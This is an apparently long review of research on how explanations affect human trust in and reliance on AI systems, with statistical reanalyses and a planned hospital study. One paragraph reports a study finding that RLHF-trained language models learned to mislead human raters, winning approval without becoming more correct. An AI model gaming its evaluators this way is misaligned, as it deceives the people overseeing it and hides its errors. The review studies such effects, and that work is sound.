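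Some explanations included evidence that the answer was wrong. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers with inconsistent explanations than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, and the researchers had not planned which ones would be inconsistent, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions themselves.

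An explanation can only help people who read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, then showed them an AI's prediction and let them revise their own. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds viewing the AI's prediction and revising their answer. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation as an attention check, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. It appeared in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. People generally took longer when the AI disagreed with them. Researchers who find that an explanation had no effect should therefore check how long people looked at it, especially when the AI disagreed with them.

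### Changing acceptance without improving judgement

Features other than explanations can also make people more willing to accept answers. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant to plan everyday purchases and trips. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person received one suitable plan and two that broke a stated requirement, such as having a door lock delivered in two weeks when the user needed it installed within one.

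People who had answered questions accepted 76% of the suitable plans unchanged and 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 61% and 39% in the other group. These figures give a d′ of 0.66 with questions and 0.56 without, a difference well within the margin of error, and a c of −0.38 with questions and 0 without. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the plans, compared with 81 seconds in the other group.

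Part of the increase was reasonable, because the assistant had adapted its plans to people's answers. But this did not ensure that a plan met the other requirements. People accepted 60% of plans with a fault in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues think that people who have just answered a question may feel understood and check the reply less carefully.

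Researchers can also mistake a shift in the other direction for an improvement. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that interventions designed to help people use language models' advice reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Suppose a warning lowers the false-alarm rate from 60% to 45% and the hit rate from 85% to 75% (invented numbers). Over-reliance has fallen by 15 points because people have become more suspicious of all answers, including the right ones, but d′ has barely moved, from 0.78 to 0.80.

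The way developers train a model can make its mistakes harder to detect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and solutions to programming problems. After this training, the models convinced people more often but were not right more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Someone comparing the models before and after training could easily have concluded that training had made them more competent.

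### Arguments for and against, and reasoning traces

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of text that a language model can show with its answer. The researchers recruited high school graduates to judge answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but the researchers expected that few could solve the problems.

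All the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, an argument that the answer was right, arguments for and against it, R1's full reasoning trace, or a summary of the trace. Other models wrote the arguments and summaries.

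The first two columns and the last one below come from the paper, and d′ and c are calculated from the first two.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |
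| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They argue that people who saw traces accepted answers indiscriminately, citing the 54.0% of wrong answers that these people accepted.

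But people who saw only the answers accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones. People who also saw full traces accepted almost the same share of wrong answers and many more right ones, so their d′ was as high as that of people who saw arguments for and against. The trace group differed from the arguments group in bias, as it was readier to accept answers. Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answers-only group, but by their own figures the summaries did so too. A second set of figures in the paper differs by up to about two percentage points but puts the five values of d′ in the same order.

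The next question is how much of this could be chance. The standard error of d′ is approximately:

√[ H(1 − H) / (n × h²) + F(1 − F) / (n × f²) ]

H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates, n is the number of judgements each rate is based on, and h and f are the heights of the normal curve at z(H) and z(F). Each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so if the judgements were independent, the standard error is about 0.18 for every group. The table shows how this affects comparisons between groups.

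| Comparison | Difference in d′ | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace and answers only | 0.42 | ±0.50 |
| Arguments for and against and answers only | 0.38 | ±0.50 |
| Full trace and arguments for and against | 0.04 | ±0.51 |
| Average of the four explanation groups and answers only | 0.33 | ±0.39 |

None of these differences is clearly greater than zero, even when all four explanation groups are combined. The study therefore can't show that any of the explanations improved discrimination, or that one was better than the others. The evidence for persuasion is also weak. The largest shift in c, between the answers-only group and the group with one-sided arguments, is 0.24, with a margin of error of about 0.25.

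The judgements were not independent either. All participants saw the same four problems among their eight, so about half of each group's judgements of wrong answers came from two problems. An obvious blunder in the trace for one of those two could have noticeably raised the whole group's d′. Even if the judgements were independent, researchers would need about 80 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4. Preferably, they would also use many more shared problems.

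If the traces did help, people may not have needed to follow the mathematics. Someone who can't find the mistake may still suspect one when a trace runs for pages or keeps reversing itself. Researchers could test this by cutting all the traces to the same length or removing the expressions of doubt.

The arguments against an answer may likewise have worked mainly as a general warning. In an example from the paper, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes someone could make in such a calculation, like forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any in R1's solution. Warnings that apply equally to right and wrong answers can make people more cautious without helping them tell the two apart.

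The results also depended on what people already knew. On problems they said they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly when shown only the answer, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 58.9% with full traces. When they said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 80.0%, 61.5% and 63.6%. People who already knew the answer had little need of explanations, but the subgroups are too small to establish that explanations harm them.

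### Why "false trust" depends on the mix of answers

The last column of Palod and colleagues' main table gives false trust, their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but in their figures it was highest in the group that saw only the answers. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

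False trust also depends on how often the AI is right:

false trust = F × share of wrong answers / (H × share of right answers + F × share of wrong answers)

If R1 had been right on 90% of the problems and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would have been 9.1% in the answers-only group and 7.4% with full traces, instead of 47.3% and 41.9%. Someone who accepts every answer without judging any of them has a false-trust score of 50% in this study, but would score 10% if R1 were right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore can't compare false-trust scores across studies unless the AI was right equally often. They can compare hit and false-alarm rates even when the AI's accuracy differs, provided people don't become more or less willing to accept answers when the AI makes more mistakes.

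How often the AI is right also affects whether it helps to lean towards accepting or rejecting its answers. In this study, people with full traces and people with arguments for and against both judged about 60% of the answers correctly. If each group accepted right and wrong answers at its rates from the study, full traces would lead to 72% correct judgements and two-sided arguments to 66% with an AI that was right 90% of the time. With an AI that was right only 20% of the time, the figures would be 52% and 56%. Even with the better AI, a user might prefer the two-sided arguments if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

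## Separating calibrated trust from satisfaction

The claims manager may trust one product more because its explanations gave her good evidence that it is accurate, or because she enjoyed reading them. Her trust rating could be the same in both cases. Some researchers have reported users' preference for an explanation as if it were trust in the system.

### Preferences reported as trust

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) changed Grad-CAM so that its heat maps would cover more of an object and pick out every dog in a photograph of several dogs. They showed 13 people 250 photographs, each with the name of the object and one heat map from each method. Participants chose the map they felt best described the object, or answered "same". Grad-CAM++ received 43.9% of the votes, Grad-CAM 22.4% and "same" 33.7%. The researchers concluded that the new maps inspire greater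 trust in the model.

Both maps explained the same decisions by the same network, VGG-16, so no choice could be right or wrong. A map that covers the whole dog may look better even if the network used only the ears. The participants may have trusted VGG-16 more after seeing the new maps, but this would be an improvement only if they had trusted it too little before. Nobody asked them how accurate they thought it was. The question they answered is also unclear, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe it in one place as choosing the better description and in another as choosing the method that inspired more trust.

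Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in *SS-CAM* with ten people and six kinds of heat map, again all from one VGG-16 network. Participants chose one of the researchers' own two methods most often (20.6% of answers) and Grad-CAM least often (9.8%). Since 8.8% of the answers were "not sure", an even split would have given each method about 15%. The researchers describe their method's lead as clear superiority in human trust.

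Their paper also tests how well each map shows what the network used. They gave the network only the highlighted parts of 2,000 photographs and measured how far its confidence in its answer fell. A smaller fall means the map kept more of what mattered. Confidence fell by an average of 90.2% with the map people chose most often and 89.7% with Grad-CAM, which they chose least often. By this measure, the most popular map was no more faithful to the network than the least popular one.

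A developer choosing a display may reasonably want to know which one people like. But to learn about trust, researchers would need at least one more network with a different accuracy. They could then test whether people who view the new maps are better at recognising which network is more accurate.

### Why separate questions are not enough

Researchers can ask about satisfaction and trust in separate questions, but people may answer both from the same general impression. Overlap between the questionnaires can make this more likely. Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale also covers the system's accuracy, and some trust questionnaires cover whether the user likes using the system.

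In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) tested how far such ratings overlap. They showed 166 people two explanations of why an AI had classified a product review as fake or genuine. One was a list of reasons in plain language, written by ChatGPT, and the other highlighted words in the review. Each participant compared the two for six reviews on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better). The last column below is Cohen's d, the mean divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large.

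| Quality | What one of the items asked | Mean | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | which explanation satisfied them more | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | which was easier to understand | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | which increased their trust in the system's decision | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Mental effort | which took less effort to understand | 0.83 | 0.66 |

This does not amount to four separate successes, because the measures overlap. After allowing for measurement error, the estimated correlation was 0.95 between satisfaction and trust, and 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability.

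A common check on whether two scales measure different things is whether each explains more of the variation in its own items than it shares with the other. Satisfaction explained 75% of the variation in its items on average, and trust explained 71%. But the two correlated at 0.95, so they shared 90% of their variation (0.95²). Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that their scales failed this check and compare the overlap to a halo effect, in which one good impression raises every rating. They kept the scales separate because earlier research treats them as different ideas, but they call any differences between them provisional. Only the mental effort scale was reasonably distinct.

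We also can't tell from the ratings whether the extra trust was deserved. ChatGPT classified all six reviews correctly, so nobody saw a persuasive explanation for a wrong classification. The researchers also instructed it to explain its decisions using the clues people look for in fake reviews, such as exaggerated praise, and did not try to reproduce the classifier's own reasoning. The explanations could therefore match people's expectations closely while revealing little about how the system worked.

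Trust and satisfaction can be highly correlated without being the same thing. The ratings would also rise together if satisfying explanations led to appropriate trust, as Hoffman and colleagues expected, or if the companies with the most accurate products also wrote the best explanations. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities using ratings of a single product, or of two products that differ in every respect.

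Adjusting the trust ratings statistically for satisfaction would not help much. With a correlation of 0.95 between the two, only about 10% of the variation in trust would be left to analyse. The adjustment could also remove a real effect, since a user may be satisfied with an explanation because it showed her how accurate the system is. A better test would vary the system's accuracy while keeping the explanations equally pleasant, and measure whether trust changes.

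### When people prefer the explanation that helps them less

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people looked at photographs of 24 plates of food and decided whether fat made up more than a stated percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave recommendations. For half of the plates, it showed four other plates that it classed as similar, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients it had detected. The researchers presented the two kinds of explanation as coming from two different AIs, but set the accuracy of both at 75%.

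Sixty-five people used both. The table shows their average results, with d′ and c calculated from their success rates. Since there were only two possible answers, anyone who was right when the AI was wrong had rejected its recommendation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
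| d′ | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| c | −0.22 | −0.46 |

Participants trusted the AI that listed ingredients more, and 63% of them preferred it. Yet they were much better at catching mistakes when they saw photographs of similar plates. If the AI mistook churros for sweet potato fries, four photographs of fries could make the mistake obvious. The two AIs were equally competent, so competence could not explain the difference in trust.

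The AI was wrong on only about three plates with each type of explanation, so the success rates on those plates depend on few decisions per person. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with an almost identical design and got the same main results. They compared averages, so we can't tell whether the people who preferred the lists were the ones who missed more mistakes. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of explanation, because the AI was usually right and people did slightly better with the lists when it was.

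Which AI people preferred also depended on the task. In another experiment, 183 people saw similar explanations and were told the true fat content, but had to predict what the AI would decide. 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates, which also received a slightly higher average trust rating (3.55 against 3.40). Participants predicted the two AIs' decisions equally well. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who had to study the explanations preferred the type that took less effort, whereas people who had to judge the food could ignore the explanations and follow the AI.

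This matters for anyone who evaluates a product from a demonstration. The claims manager studies each explanation because she has no other evidence, while a handler with a long queue may only glance at it. Even a small change in procedure may affect the result. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people do the food task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay more attention. This is only weak evidence, because the group was small and consisted mainly of graduate students.

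Ratings of helpfulness can also be misleading. In Palod and colleagues' experiment on entrance-exam problems, participants rated one-sided arguments most helpful and full reasoning traces least helpful, although people who saw traces were no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers also cannot simply ask people how much an explanation affected their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that what people said about their reliance matched their behaviour only loosely.

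A good reply to all this is that people may ignore explanations they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI and its explanations, and they warn that users may ignore explanations that demand a lot of thought. A company might therefore choose a slightly less informative explanation that its staff will use over a more informative one they will skip.

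But this argument supports measuring attention, and satisfaction is a doubtful substitute for it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists too demanding to examine and relied on the AI to avoid the effort. If so, people preferred an explanation they hardly used. Researchers can measure attention more directly by recording how long people look at an explanation or whether they open its sources. They can report satisfaction separately because it may help predict whether people will keep using the system, without presenting it as evidence of calibrated trust.

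### Placebo and faulty explanations

A placebo explanation shows how much trust people give to any explanation. The idea comes from psychology. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) describes how Langer and colleagues found in 1978 that people were more likely to agree to a request if it came with a reason, and that a meaningless reason worked almost as well as a real one. A real reason worked better than a meaningless one when agreeing had greater consequences for the person being asked.

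For claims software, a placebo might be: "The system compared the details of this claim with its criteria and found that it should be paid." This looks like an explanation but would fit any claim the software decided to pay. If the real explanations raise trust by 0.8 points compared with no explanation, and an equally long and professional-looking placebo raises it by 0.6, only 0.2 points can be credited to the content of the real explanations.

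Researchers should also check that a placebo explanation carries no information. Papenmeier and colleagues highlighted four randomly chosen words in short Twitter messages that a classifier had sorted into offensive and inoffensive. When they gave the classifier only those four words, it reached the same decision as for the whole message 72% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With the important words, it did so at least 97% of the time. The random words were therefore a much poorer explanation but still carried some information, because four random words from a message of about 15 will sometimes include an offensive one.

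A deliberately faulty explanation is a stronger test because it gives people a reason to trust the system less. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers guessed people's ages from photographs, most of them after seeing a model's prediction. Some also saw a heat map from the same model, which mostly highlighted parts of the face. Others saw a heat map from a faulty model, which often highlighted the wall as well as the face because the researchers had trained the model on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. Another group saw random blobs away from the face. In all these groups, the predictions came from the good model.

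| Shown to participants | Average error in years | How clear and reasonable they found the explanations, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Prediction | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and faulty model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Participants rated even the random maps well above the middle of the scale. Neither the faulty nor the random maps significantly reduced trust, which the researchers measured by how close participants' guesses were to the model's predictions. One participant wrote that the system did badly at recognising faces "but the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

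That was sensible, because the predictions were equally good in every group and participants could compare them with the faces, so people who ignored a bad map lost nothing. The experiment shows that a visible warning sign had little effect on what people did, but it doesn't show that they would have trusted a bad model. To test that, the researchers could have shown some people the faulty model's own predictions with its own maps. The data also don't rule out a moderate effect, since the random maps could have moved people's guesses away from the predictions by up to about a year and a half.

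In another control, Chu and colleagues showed one group no heat maps but introduced the model as an AI called Pat and put a picture of it next to every prediction. The average error in this group was 8.0 years, the same as with the real maps. A name and a picture contain no information about how a model works, so if users do as well with them as with an explanation, there is little reason to credit the explanation's content.

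Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when a misleading explanation hid its bias as when a truthful one revealed it. An experiment that tested only the misleading explanation could have reported a large increase in trust, even though the lower level of trust was better calibrated.

### Explanations that agree with the user

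People may also like an explanation because it matches what they would have said themselves. This is a good reason if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the system did. If a faithful heat map shows a claims manager that the software relied on the dent in the door, she has some evidence that the software is competent. An unfaithful heat map gives her no such evidence, however sensible it looks.

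In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) varied faithfulness and agreement separately. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to recommend or reject image classifiers in two tasks. The doctors were the experts and the students the laypeople in the first task, where the classifiers told two lung conditions apart on chest X-rays. The roles were reversed in the second, where the classifiers told male from female monarch butterflies, because the researchers taught only the students how to do this.

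For each classifier, participants saw a heat map and a score from 0 to 1 for how faithful the map was. The researchers made up both, with scores close to 0 or 1 and maps that highlighted either the relevant part of the picture or an irrelevant one. They told everyone that all the classifiers were 97% accurate. Answers ranged from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend), and the table shows how much each factor changed the average answer.

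| Group | Agreement, faithful maps | Agreement, unfaithful maps | Faithfulness, sensible maps | Faithfulness, odd maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Experts, butterflies | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Laypeople, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Laypeople, butterflies | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The second column of numbers is the most worrying. Even when the faithfulness score showed that a map hardly described the classifier, experts were over a point more favourable if the map highlighted the right place, when they should have ignored what it highlighted. One doctor said that seeing the heat maps was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores.

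Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on agreement and laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong for such a small study, as all the effects of agreement were statistically significant. The evidence about laypeople is much weaker, because only one of their four faithfulness effects was significant (0.80, for butterflies) and they hardly responded to anything on the X-rays. Real products seldom come with a faithfulness score, so laypeople would usually have less information on which to base their trust than they had in the study.

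Experts in a subject can still like the wrong explanation. They can notice when a system uses irrelevant evidence, as Jacovi and colleagues said they must if seeing its reasoning is to justify trust. But the same knowledge makes a sensible-looking explanation persuasive even when it is unfaithful. A study with expert participants should include some sensible-looking but unfaithful explanations to measure how much the experts' trust depends on appearances.

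### Varying accuracy and polish separately

The clearest way to separate trust in a system from liking for its explanations is to vary the system's accuracy and the explanations' polish in the same experiment. Suppose researchers have an accurate and a weak version of the claims software, and write polished and plain explanations for each. Four groups of people each see one combination and rate their trust in the software from 1 to 7. The averages below are invented.

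| | Polished explanations | Plain explanations | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system | 5.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Weak system | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Effect of accuracy | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

Polished explanations raise trust ratings by a full point, while accuracy raises them by only 0.2. A study with just two groups could easily miss this. If the better vendor also writes better explanations, researchers will compare an accurate, polished product with a weak, plain one. They will find trust ratings of 5.6 and 4.4 and may conclude that users recognise the more competent system, even though accuracy accounts for only 0.2 points of the 1.2-point difference.

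When the explanation styles are swapped, the accurate system with plain explanations gets 4.6 and the weak one with polished explanations gets 5.4, so people trust the worse system more. Averaging the two differences (accurate minus weak) gives the effect of accuracy, (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2, assuming polish affects both systems equally.

The same thing can happen when people choose between two systems. If their impressions follow the standard model, with a standard deviation of one point for each system, 80% would choose the accurate system in the natural pair. Only 29% would choose it in the reversed pair, and about 56% would if the explanations were equally polished. Researchers who tested only the natural pair could therefore overestimate how well people recognize the more accurate system.

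In small studies, researchers are especially likely to confuse the effect of polish on trust with the effect of accuracy. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, researchers need about 16 people at each level of polish to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. They need about 390 people at each level of accuracy to have the same chance of detecting its effect. A study of 60 people would almost certainly find that more polished explanations raise trust, but would probably find no significant effect of accuracy.

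The polished and plain versions must give the same reasons, so that they differ only in presentation. An editor could improve the wording and layout without adding or removing facts, and independent judges could check that the content is the same. If the explanations highlight text, both versions should highlight the same number of words, since people tend to prefer explanations with more highlighting. A satisfaction questionnaire can check whether people like the polished version more, and trust ratings can then show whether that preference affects their view of the system.

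Papenmeier and colleagues used a larger crossed design, although they varied how faithful the explanations were instead of how polished. Participants played a social media administrator looking for offensive messages. They first classified 15 messages themselves, then saw the same messages with a classifier's decisions. Depending on the group, the classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and it showed the words that had influenced it most, randomly chosen words or no explanation. The nine groups had 286 valid participants in total. The table gives their average trust on a 19-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5.

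| Accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In this experiment, trust depended more on the classifier's accuracy than on the type of explanation, and explanations did not make a bad classifier look good. Trust averaged over the types of explanation rose from about 2.0 for the worst classifier to 2.8 for the best. Trust averaged over the classifiers ranged only from 2.3 with random highlights to 2.5 with no highlights.

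However, accuracy was unusually easy to see. People had just classified the same messages, so they could recognise most mistakes without any explanation, and a classifier that is wrong 97% of the time is easy to spot. The claims manager would have much less evidence of accuracy. The result shows that people's trust can follow accuracy when they see it directly, but it doesn't show that they can infer accuracy from explanations.

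A crossed design can test that inference too. An informative explanation should raise trust in a good system and lower it in a bad one, widening the gap between them. In this experiment, the gap between the best and worst classifiers was 1.0 without explanations, 0.8 with faithful highlights and 0.7 with random ones. With about 32 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the faithful highlights helped people tell the classifiers apart.

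Participants also rated how predictable the system was. The researchers had made the worst classifier by training the best one on reversed labels, so it nearly always gave the opposite answer and should have been just as predictable. Participants still rated its predictability at about 2.0, compared with about 3.0 for the best one. They seem to have answered from a general impression of quality, as the people who compared explanations of fake reviews may have done.

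Participants' behaviour did not match their trust ratings. Papenmeier and colleagues measured how often people switched from a correct classification to the system's wrong answer. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 36% of possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with no explanation, even though the group without explanations had reported the most trust. Each participant had only about one chance to make this mistake, so each percentage is based on roughly 30 decisions, and the researchers call the results ambiguous. If the pattern is real, the explanations lowered the trust people reported but made them more likely to accept an error.

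Researchers could also apply the same-answer rule in a crossed study where people can't easily check the answers. Any effect of accuracy on trust would then have to come from the content of the explanations, and any effect of polish from their presentation.

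## Planning one study with all the measures

A hospital wants a system that answers staff questions about medicines, such as whether two drugs can share an infusion line, and two vendors offer one. (The hospital, its study and its figures are invented.) The hospital's pharmacists could write reference answers to several hundred questions and score both systems against them. But the vendors replace their models several times a year, and the pharmacists would have to score each new version. The purchasing committee would rather have some staff read a few dozen answers with explanations and say which system is better.

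The hospital pays for the labelled questions once and uses them to measure how well staff choose the better system. The committee can then decide whether staff trials alone are good enough to rely on in future. The hospital also has to decide whether to show explanations on the wards, where nurses judge one answer at a time.

### What a correct choice is worth

Suppose one system is right on 90% of questions and the other on 70%, and a user follows every answer from the system she picks. If she picks the better one with probability p, the percentage of answers she gets right is, on average:

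90p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + 20p

Choosing a system by coin toss gives 80% right answers, a p of 0.65 gives 83%, and perfect choosing gives 90%. Explanations that raise p from 0.5 to 0.65 therefore add 3 percentage points, and a labelled test that always identified the better system would add another 7. If staff ask 50,000 questions a year, those 7 points amount to 3,500 more right answers, which the committee can weigh against the cost of the pharmacists' time.

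A user who picks the more accurate system with probability p loses, on average, gap × (1 − p) points of accuracy compared with someone who always picks it. At the invented success rates plotted earlier for people who saw explanations, this loss is 0.9 points at an accuracy gap of 2 points, about 3 at gaps of 10 and 20, and close to zero at 60. A wrong choice loses few points when the gap is small, and people rarely choose wrong when it is large, so the study should concentrate on gaps of 10 to 20 points.

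Taking a majority vote can make the committee more or less accurate than its individual members. If nine people each choose correctly 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 83% of the time. But they all see the same explanations, and if the weaker system's explanations are so polished that only 29% of people choose correctly, the majority is right 9% of the time.

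The formula also doesn't account for users catching the chosen system's errors, because it assumes that they follow every answer. A nurse who uses the 70% system, spots two thirds of its errors and gets the right answers from a pharmacist instead is right 90% of the time, as often as a colleague who follows every answer from the 90% system. The hospital has to measure separately how well nurses catch errors.

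### Systems and questions

The two products make only one pair, so the hospital adds older versions, other products and copies with access to fewer reference documents. It forms eight pairs that share no system, four with a gap of about 10 points and four with a gap of about 20. In half of the pairs at each gap, the more accurate system has the more polished explanations. In the other half, editors make the less accurate system's explanations the more polished ones without changing the reasons given, as in the crossed designs described earlier.

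Pharmacists score every system on the same 400 real questions from staff. This measures the gap between two systems' scores to within about five points either way, so a pair with a measured gap of 2 points would be useless because either system could be the better one. The questions need short answers, such as "yes" or a dose, so that two systems can give the same answer.

Each participant judges four pairs of systems on six questions each. For two pairs, the hospital selects questions on which both systems give the same answer. For the other two, it draws questions at random, as in a vendor's demonstration. If the systems are 90% and 70% accurate, with independent errors and yes-or-no answers, they will disagree on about two of the six random questions. The hospital rotates the pairs so that each appears equally often with each kind of question. Nobody judges a pair twice, because the second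 choice would probably repeat the first. Every system appears without its name, in the same layout, and equally often on the left and right.

### Conditions and participants

The hospital randomly assigns participants to see answers only, answers with placebo explanations, or answers with real explanations. The placebos for both systems in a pair come from the same pool, so that neither system has a recognisable style. The answers-only group skips the same-answer questions because they could only guess between two identical answers.

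The participants should be nurses and ward pharmacists, because they will use the system. Most researchers recruit people who are easier to find. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers and found that 59% had used people with no experience of either the task or the AI system. Inexperience can change the results. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), people had great difficulty finding a classifier's mistakes on unfamiliar material, and example-based explanations did not help them find more.

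But expertise doesn't guarantee good judgement. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a simulation of clinical decision support, written explanations led clinicians to rely far too much on the AI. This is another reason to test the hospital's own staff instead of assuming they will be more careful than laypeople.

Participants should also work at a realistic pace. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) recommends time limits for experts because, with unlimited time, they may do so well that an AI has nothing to add. The hospital can time a few nurses looking up medicines during a shift and set the limit accordingly.

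If it can't recruit enough staff and wants to use crowd workers for part of the study, it should first test staff and crowd workers on the same pairs, including some on a subject both groups know equally well. Han and colleagues created such a subject in their study of doctors and students by teaching both groups to tell monarch from viceroy butterflies. If staff and crowd workers differ even on that subject, something other than medical knowledge separates them, such as motivation or experience with online tasks.

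### Paying for correct judgements

The hospital pays participants for their time and adds $3 for each correct choice of system. In a second session, each participant sees 30 answers from a single system and decides whether to use each one or ask the on-call pharmacist. Ten of the answers are wrong. The hospital considers using a wrong answer three times as bad as making an unnecessary call, so participants lose 60 cents for each wrong answer they use and 20 cents for each right answer they refer. They start with $10, which is enough to cover the loss from misjudging all 30.

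Under these rules, it pays to use an answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Someone who learns nothing from the explanations should refer all 30 answers and lose $4, because using them all would lose $6. Participants therefore need to know the payment rule and that a third of the answers are wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't call a decision flawed unless participants had enough information for an ideal decision-maker to work out the best one. Of 39 studies that reported flawed decisions with AI, only ten met this standard in at least one condition. Hullman and colleagues also say researchers should score decisions by the same rule they use to pay for them. For example, if the hospital paid equally for every correct judgement, it could not blame nurses for making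 too few calls.

Telling all participants the share of wrong answers gives them less reason to treat a stronger system more leniently. The drawback is that this session measures whether they can spot errors, but not how much they trust the system overall.

Deductions make careful checking more worthwhile. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational user accepts an AI's answer without solving the problem herself if:

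chance that the AI is right ≥ chance that she would be right − effort / (reward + penalty)

If a user values the effort of solving the problem herself at 20 cents and a right answer earns her 50 cents, she should accept the AI's answer unless her own would be at least 40 percentage points more likely to be right. Adding a 50-cent penalty for wrong answers lowers this threshold to 20 points.

The hospital should not pay people extra for choosing to solve problems themselves. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned six pence for each correct answer. Another earned three pence, plus three more if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. The share of photographs on which people simply accepted the AI's answer fell from 50.5% to 13.0% overall, and from 73.4% to 29.7% even on photographs that the AI classified better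 than people. Overall accuracy dropped slightly, and some participants said that when they already agreed with the AI, they chose to solve the problem themselves just to collect the bonus.

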